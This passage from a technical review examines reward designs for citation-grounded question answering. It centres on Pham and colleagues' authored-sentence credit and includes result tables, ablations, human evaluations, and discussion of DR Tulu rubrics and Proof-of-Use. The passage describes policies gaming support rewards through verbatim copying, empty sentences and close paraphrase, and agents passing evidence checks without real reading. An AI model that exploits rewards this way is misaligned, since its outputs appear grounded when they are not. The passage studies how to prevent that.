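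Graded credit changes the advantages only when several sentences earn credit. If the last sentence had passed with p = 0.6, its advantage would still be 1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. But suppose the policy replaced the unsupported sentence with a supported one in its own words, which the checker accepted with p = 0.6. That sentence would get an advantage of about −0.04 and the other supported sentence +1.65, so training would slightly discourage a correct sentence because of its lower score. A yes-or-no credit would give both +1. If a checker gives reworded text lower scores, graded credit therefore favours sentences that stay closer to the source.

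### Results on four models

Pham and colleagues trained and tested the same four models on the same sets of questions as before, for a total of 20 combinations. At the median, the authored error rate fell by 38% and the number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by 46%. Both improved in every combination. The Gemma judge measured the errors and the smaller MiniCheck counted the supported sentences. Neither was used in training.

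The table gives averages over the five sets, with the untrained model first and the trained one second.

| Model | Authored error rate | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% / 2.9% | 2.2 / 3.0 | 28.1% / 22.2% | 4.9% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% / 5.4% | 2.2 / 3.0 | 29.8% / 24.0% | 5.3% / 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% / 10.9% | 1.1 / 1.6 | 38.0% / 24.8% | 4.7% / 0.7% |
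| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% / 16.1% | 0.9 / 1.6 | 40.3% / 24.5% | 4.3% / 2.5% |

The copy share, the empty share and the refusal rate fell in all 20 combinations, but the policies still took more than a fifth of their words from verbatim runs.

The number of unsupported authored sentences per answer fell in 16 combinations, and none of the four increases was statistically significant. This count matters because an answer with more authored sentences can contain more errors even if its error rate is lower. The unsupported share of all sentences, including copied ones, fell in 18 combinations, even though authored sentences replaced copied ones and fail more often.

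The other training methods also lowered the authored error rate, by a median of 31% to 36%, but the models trained with them took a shortcut in 55 of 60 cases, as described earlier. In the remaining five cases, authored-sentence credit led to a lower error rate once and a similar rate four times, and to 0.4 to 0.8 more supported authored sentences per answer.

The sentence reward, which credits every supported sentence whether copied or not, had a lower average error rate than authored-sentence credit on three of the four models. Pham and colleagues exclude any result with a shortcut before ranking the methods, and authored-sentence credit then has the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations. That number falls to eight if a shortcut has to be a change of ten points instead of three. The better argument for authored-sentence credit is that the policy keeps writing its own sentences.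 It produced more supported authored sentences than the sentence reward did, about 50% more on Llama-3.1-8B and about 70% more on Llama-3.2-3B.

### Which parts of the method matter

Pham and colleagues tested the parts by changing one at a time and retraining Qwen3.5-9B. The figures are averages over the five sets of questions.

| Version | Authored error rate | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Empty share |
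|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% |
| Full method | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% |
| No copy test | 2.5% | 2.6 | 33.3% | 11.2% |
| No test for empty sentences | 4.0% | 2.9 | 21.3% | 19.1% |
| Whole answers compared | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25.1% | 18.3% |
| Yes-or-no credit | 3.5% | 3.0 | 20.9% | 12.8% |
| Sentence reward (no tests, yes-or-no credit) | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 25.7% |

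Without the copy test, the copy share rose above the untrained model's. The error rate fell slightly, which shows again why the error rate can't be used alone. Without the test for empty sentences, the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%, above the untrained model's 6.2%.

The version that compares whole answers copied less than the untrained model. So denying credit to copied sentences seems enough to stop copying from rising, and comparing sentences mainly makes the policy's own sentences more reliable. The whole-answer version adds up the credits in an answer, which rewards longer answers and may explain why it wrote the largest number of supported sentences.

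The smaller differences in the table are uncertain because most versions were trained only once, and the two runs of the full method had error rates of 4.5% and 3.4% on ASQA.

### What people and whole-answer judges found

For each of 250 ELI5 questions, two annotators read one random authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the trained version, without knowing which model had written which. They found 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences unsupported, against 24.8% of the trained model's. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 100. The reduction is about a quarter, smaller than the 38% the Gemma judge measured for the same model and questions. The annotators agreed reasonably well (kappa 0.65). This was the only direct human comparison of sentences before and after training.

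People and judges also compared whole answers. In the table, 50% means no preference, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Authored-sentence credit compared with | Gemma judge | Mistral judge | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 51.0% | 49.1% | 56.7% |
| KL penalty | 56.4% | 55.9% | 59.3% |
| Copy penalty | 64.6% | 68.9% | not tested |
| Sentence reward | 51.5% | 51.1% | not tested |

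The annotators saw only 75 pairs for each comparison. In the comparison with the untrained model, they preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the untrained model's 12 times, and called the rest ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

The judges found the trained model's answers about as good as the untrained model's. This fits the evidence from readers that paraphrase is often no more useful than quotation. The trained model's answers covered 46.8% of the key points in the reference answers, compared with 45.0% before training.

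Pham and colleagues print an answer that suggests one reason the gain is small. When asked for the tax rate on California lottery winnings, the trained Qwen3.5-4B explained the state and federal rules correctly, then added that jackpot winners can choose one payment or 30 annual ones. The added sentence is supported and authored, so it earns credit even though it has nothing to do with tax. None of the three tests checks whether a sentence helps answer the question.

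### Close paraphrase still earns credit

The copy test compares strings of words, so a close paraphrase such as "The ferry company Norlin purchased its rival Estra during 2011" counts as the policy's own writing and can earn full credit.

The checker also encourages this kind of sentence, because it accepts authored sentences more often the closer they are to a source sentence. A policy that gets no credit for copying could still raise its credit by staying as close to the source as the copy test allows.

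The trained policies didn't do this. Only 9.2% of their authored sentences had between 40% and 50% of their words in copied runs, compared with 11.3% for the untrained models. They also wrote fewer near-copies, defined as authored sentences with a ROUGE-L of at least 0.8, in 17 of the 20 combinations. The policies wrote more authored sentences overall, but the typical one was as close to its source as before, with a median ROUGE-L of 0.42 before and after training. Pham and colleagues didn't measure how many of these sentences combine passages or draw a conclusion, so their results don't show whether the method encourages synthesis.

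A longer run or a weaker KL penalty would give the policy more opportunity to find close paraphrase.

Like the usual copy measures, the copy test ignores quotation marks, so a policy would lose credit even when it quoted its evidence openly. Pham and colleagues suggest using an ordinary support reward when people want verbatim quotation. This reward would bring back the incentive to copy without quotation marks, unless it also required them.

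### Fewer refusals, including correct ones

A refusal gets no credit if the checker finds it unsupported by the passages, or supported by the question alone. Like an invented claim, it then gets the lowest advantage in its group, even when refusing is correct. After training, Qwen3.5-9B declined to answer only 0.2% of questions, down from 4.9%.

Most of the untrained models' refusals were correct, because the passages didn't contain the answer. The trained models answered most of those questions anyway. In 181 such pairs, the new answers had a win rate of 32.3% against the refusals, as scored by the Gemma judge. The judge rejected only 5.5% of the new answers' authored sentences, so the answers weren't mostly invented. They seem to have reported something in the passages that didn't answer the question.

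When the passages contained the answer, models trained with the method had a lower error rate than the untrained model in 19 of the 20 combinations and wrote more supported authored sentences in all 20. Pham and colleagues propose adding a separate objective for justified refusals, but they haven't tested it. Research agents need such an objective more than the models in these experiments do, because an agent's searches often fail to find an answer.

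### Remedies without a measurement of copying

The evidence that the other remedies reduce copying is weaker. Several are worth using for other reasons, and developers can combine them with authored-sentence credit.

| Remedy | What researchers have tested | Was copying measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Authored-sentence credit | training of four models, tested on five sets of questions | yes, before and after training |
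| Rewording the judge's definition of full support | three instructions for a related judge, without training on them | only the judge's preference for copied text |
| Screening the checker with the four-cell test | nothing published | no |
| Adding content rubrics to a citation reward | training of two research agents | no |
| Changing the evidence to see whether the agent uses it | training of one research agent | no |

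### Rewording the judge's definition

The prompt for DeepRubric's citation judge calls for a statement that is almost identical to its source. That phrase would be easy to delete, but no one seems to have published a comparison of the judge with and without it.

Pham and colleagues ran the closest test, on their whole-answer judge. Before comparing any trained models, they wrote three versions of the judge's instructions and tried each on 404 pairs with the same content, one a verbatim sentence from the passage and the other in a model's words. The Gemma judge chose the copied form 44.8%, 47.2% and 45.9% of the time, so it slightly favoured the model's words under all three versions. They kept the second version, in which quoting is neither a merit nor a fault. With those same instructions, the Mistral judge chose the copied form 62.9% of the time.

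In this test, changing the judge mattered much more than changing the instructions. But none of the three versions of the instructions required near-identical wording, so the test didn't measure how much harm that phrase does. The judge was also choosing the better of two answers, not deciding whether a source supports a claim. A developer could run similar pairs through a citation judge before training, and should repeat the test after changing the judge.

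### Screening the checker before training

The four-cell test can show whether a checker rejects faithful paraphrases or accepts altered copies. Nobody seems to have compared a policy trained with a checker that passed such a test to one trained with a checker that failed, so the test's effect on copying is unknown. Its benefit is limited because, by the earlier arithmetic, even a perfect checker would give a copied sentence about 0.10 more reward on RAGTruth. Training the checker on counterexamples has the same limit.

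Screening would do more if combined with authored-sentence credit, which gives copied sentences no reward. A checker that unfairly rejects paraphrases would then favor close paraphrase instead of copying, and the copy test can't detect close paraphrase. The low-overlap claims in the four-cell test directly measure these unfair rejections.

### Content rubrics

The rubrics of DR Tulu and DeepRubric probably stop models from getting high rewards for one-sentence answers and refusals, but their effect on copying is unknown. Shao and colleagues expect new criteria to penalise copying, but DR Tulu's design makes this harder than it sounds.

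The model that writes new criteria receives the sampled answers and their search results, so it can detect copied text. The judge that applies the criteria receives only the question, the answer and one criterion. When that criterion penalises verbatim copying, the judge has no source to compare with the answer, so its verdict is a guess unless the criterion quotes the copied sentence.

In one experiment, Shao and colleagues used the small Qwen3-8B both to write the criteria and to judge the answers. To save space, they gave the criteria writer only the final answers, so neither the writer nor the judge could see the sources. This version still averaged 58.3 on four benchmarks, compared with 59.6 for the version with GPT models, so benchmark scores might not reveal a policy that copies. Giving the judge the cited snippets, or measuring the copy share by matching text, would make copying detectable.

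Rubrics can reward synthesis directly if they include a criterion for it. Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on 47 expert-written questions about disease-causing gene variants. One measure was whether a report states how several sources relate to each other, which a writer can rarely copy from a single source. DR Tulu did much better on this than Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, and was competitive with much larger commercial systems. The result suggests that the citation reward didn't prevent synthesis. It doesn't show that the rubric taught the model to synthesise, because DR Tulu had also learned from GPT-5's example reports before reinforcement learning.

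### Changing the evidence in Proof-of-Use

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different failure, in which a research agent calls its search tools but then reasons as if it hadn't read the results. Their agent must begin each reasoning step after a search by stating whether the results helped and, if so, which ones it is using. A reward then checks whether that judgment depends on the evidence.

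If the agent answered "yes", the training procedure replaces the cited results with off-topic text and measures the agent's probability of answering "yes" again. If that probability drops from 0.9 to 0.2, the reward is 0.7, and if it stays at 0.9, the reward is zero. If the agent answered "no", the procedure replaces one result with a relevant-looking passage written by a language model, and the reward is the increase in the agent's probability of answering "yes". The procedure does this at only one random step per answer to reduce computation.

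The total reward is the average of this score, a score for valid citations and a score for the final answer. At first, the answer score is mostly a support reward, a judge's rating of how well the cited evidence backs the answer. It shifts towards correctness as the agent gets more questions right. Ma and colleagues report that training became unstable and often collapsed without the support reward.

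The new agent is a seven-billion-parameter model trained on questions that require combining several facts. On one of its two training datasets, 2WikiMultihopQA, a judge marked 78.0% of its answers correct. Another agent with the same search tools, trained only on format and correct answers, scored 67.4%. That agent made 94.6% of its tool calls to web search and rarely opened a page, while the new agent spread its calls more evenly.

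Ma and colleagues didn't measure copying, and their reward seems unlikely to reduce it. An agent that copies a sentence from a search result depends completely on that result, so it passes the test as easily as an agent that reasons from the result. The answers in these experiments were also short, which left little room for copying. In longer reports, the reward's support component would encourage copying, especially early in training.

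An agent may be able to pass the test without reading closely. Off-topic text shares few words with the question, so the agent could just notice whether the results look relevant. It also earns credit for finding the passage inserted after a "no" helpful, even if that passage is false. A stricter version would change one fact in the evidence and keep the rest of the wording, as VitaminC does, then check whether the final answer changes too. An agent that copies would still pass, because its copied sentence would also change.
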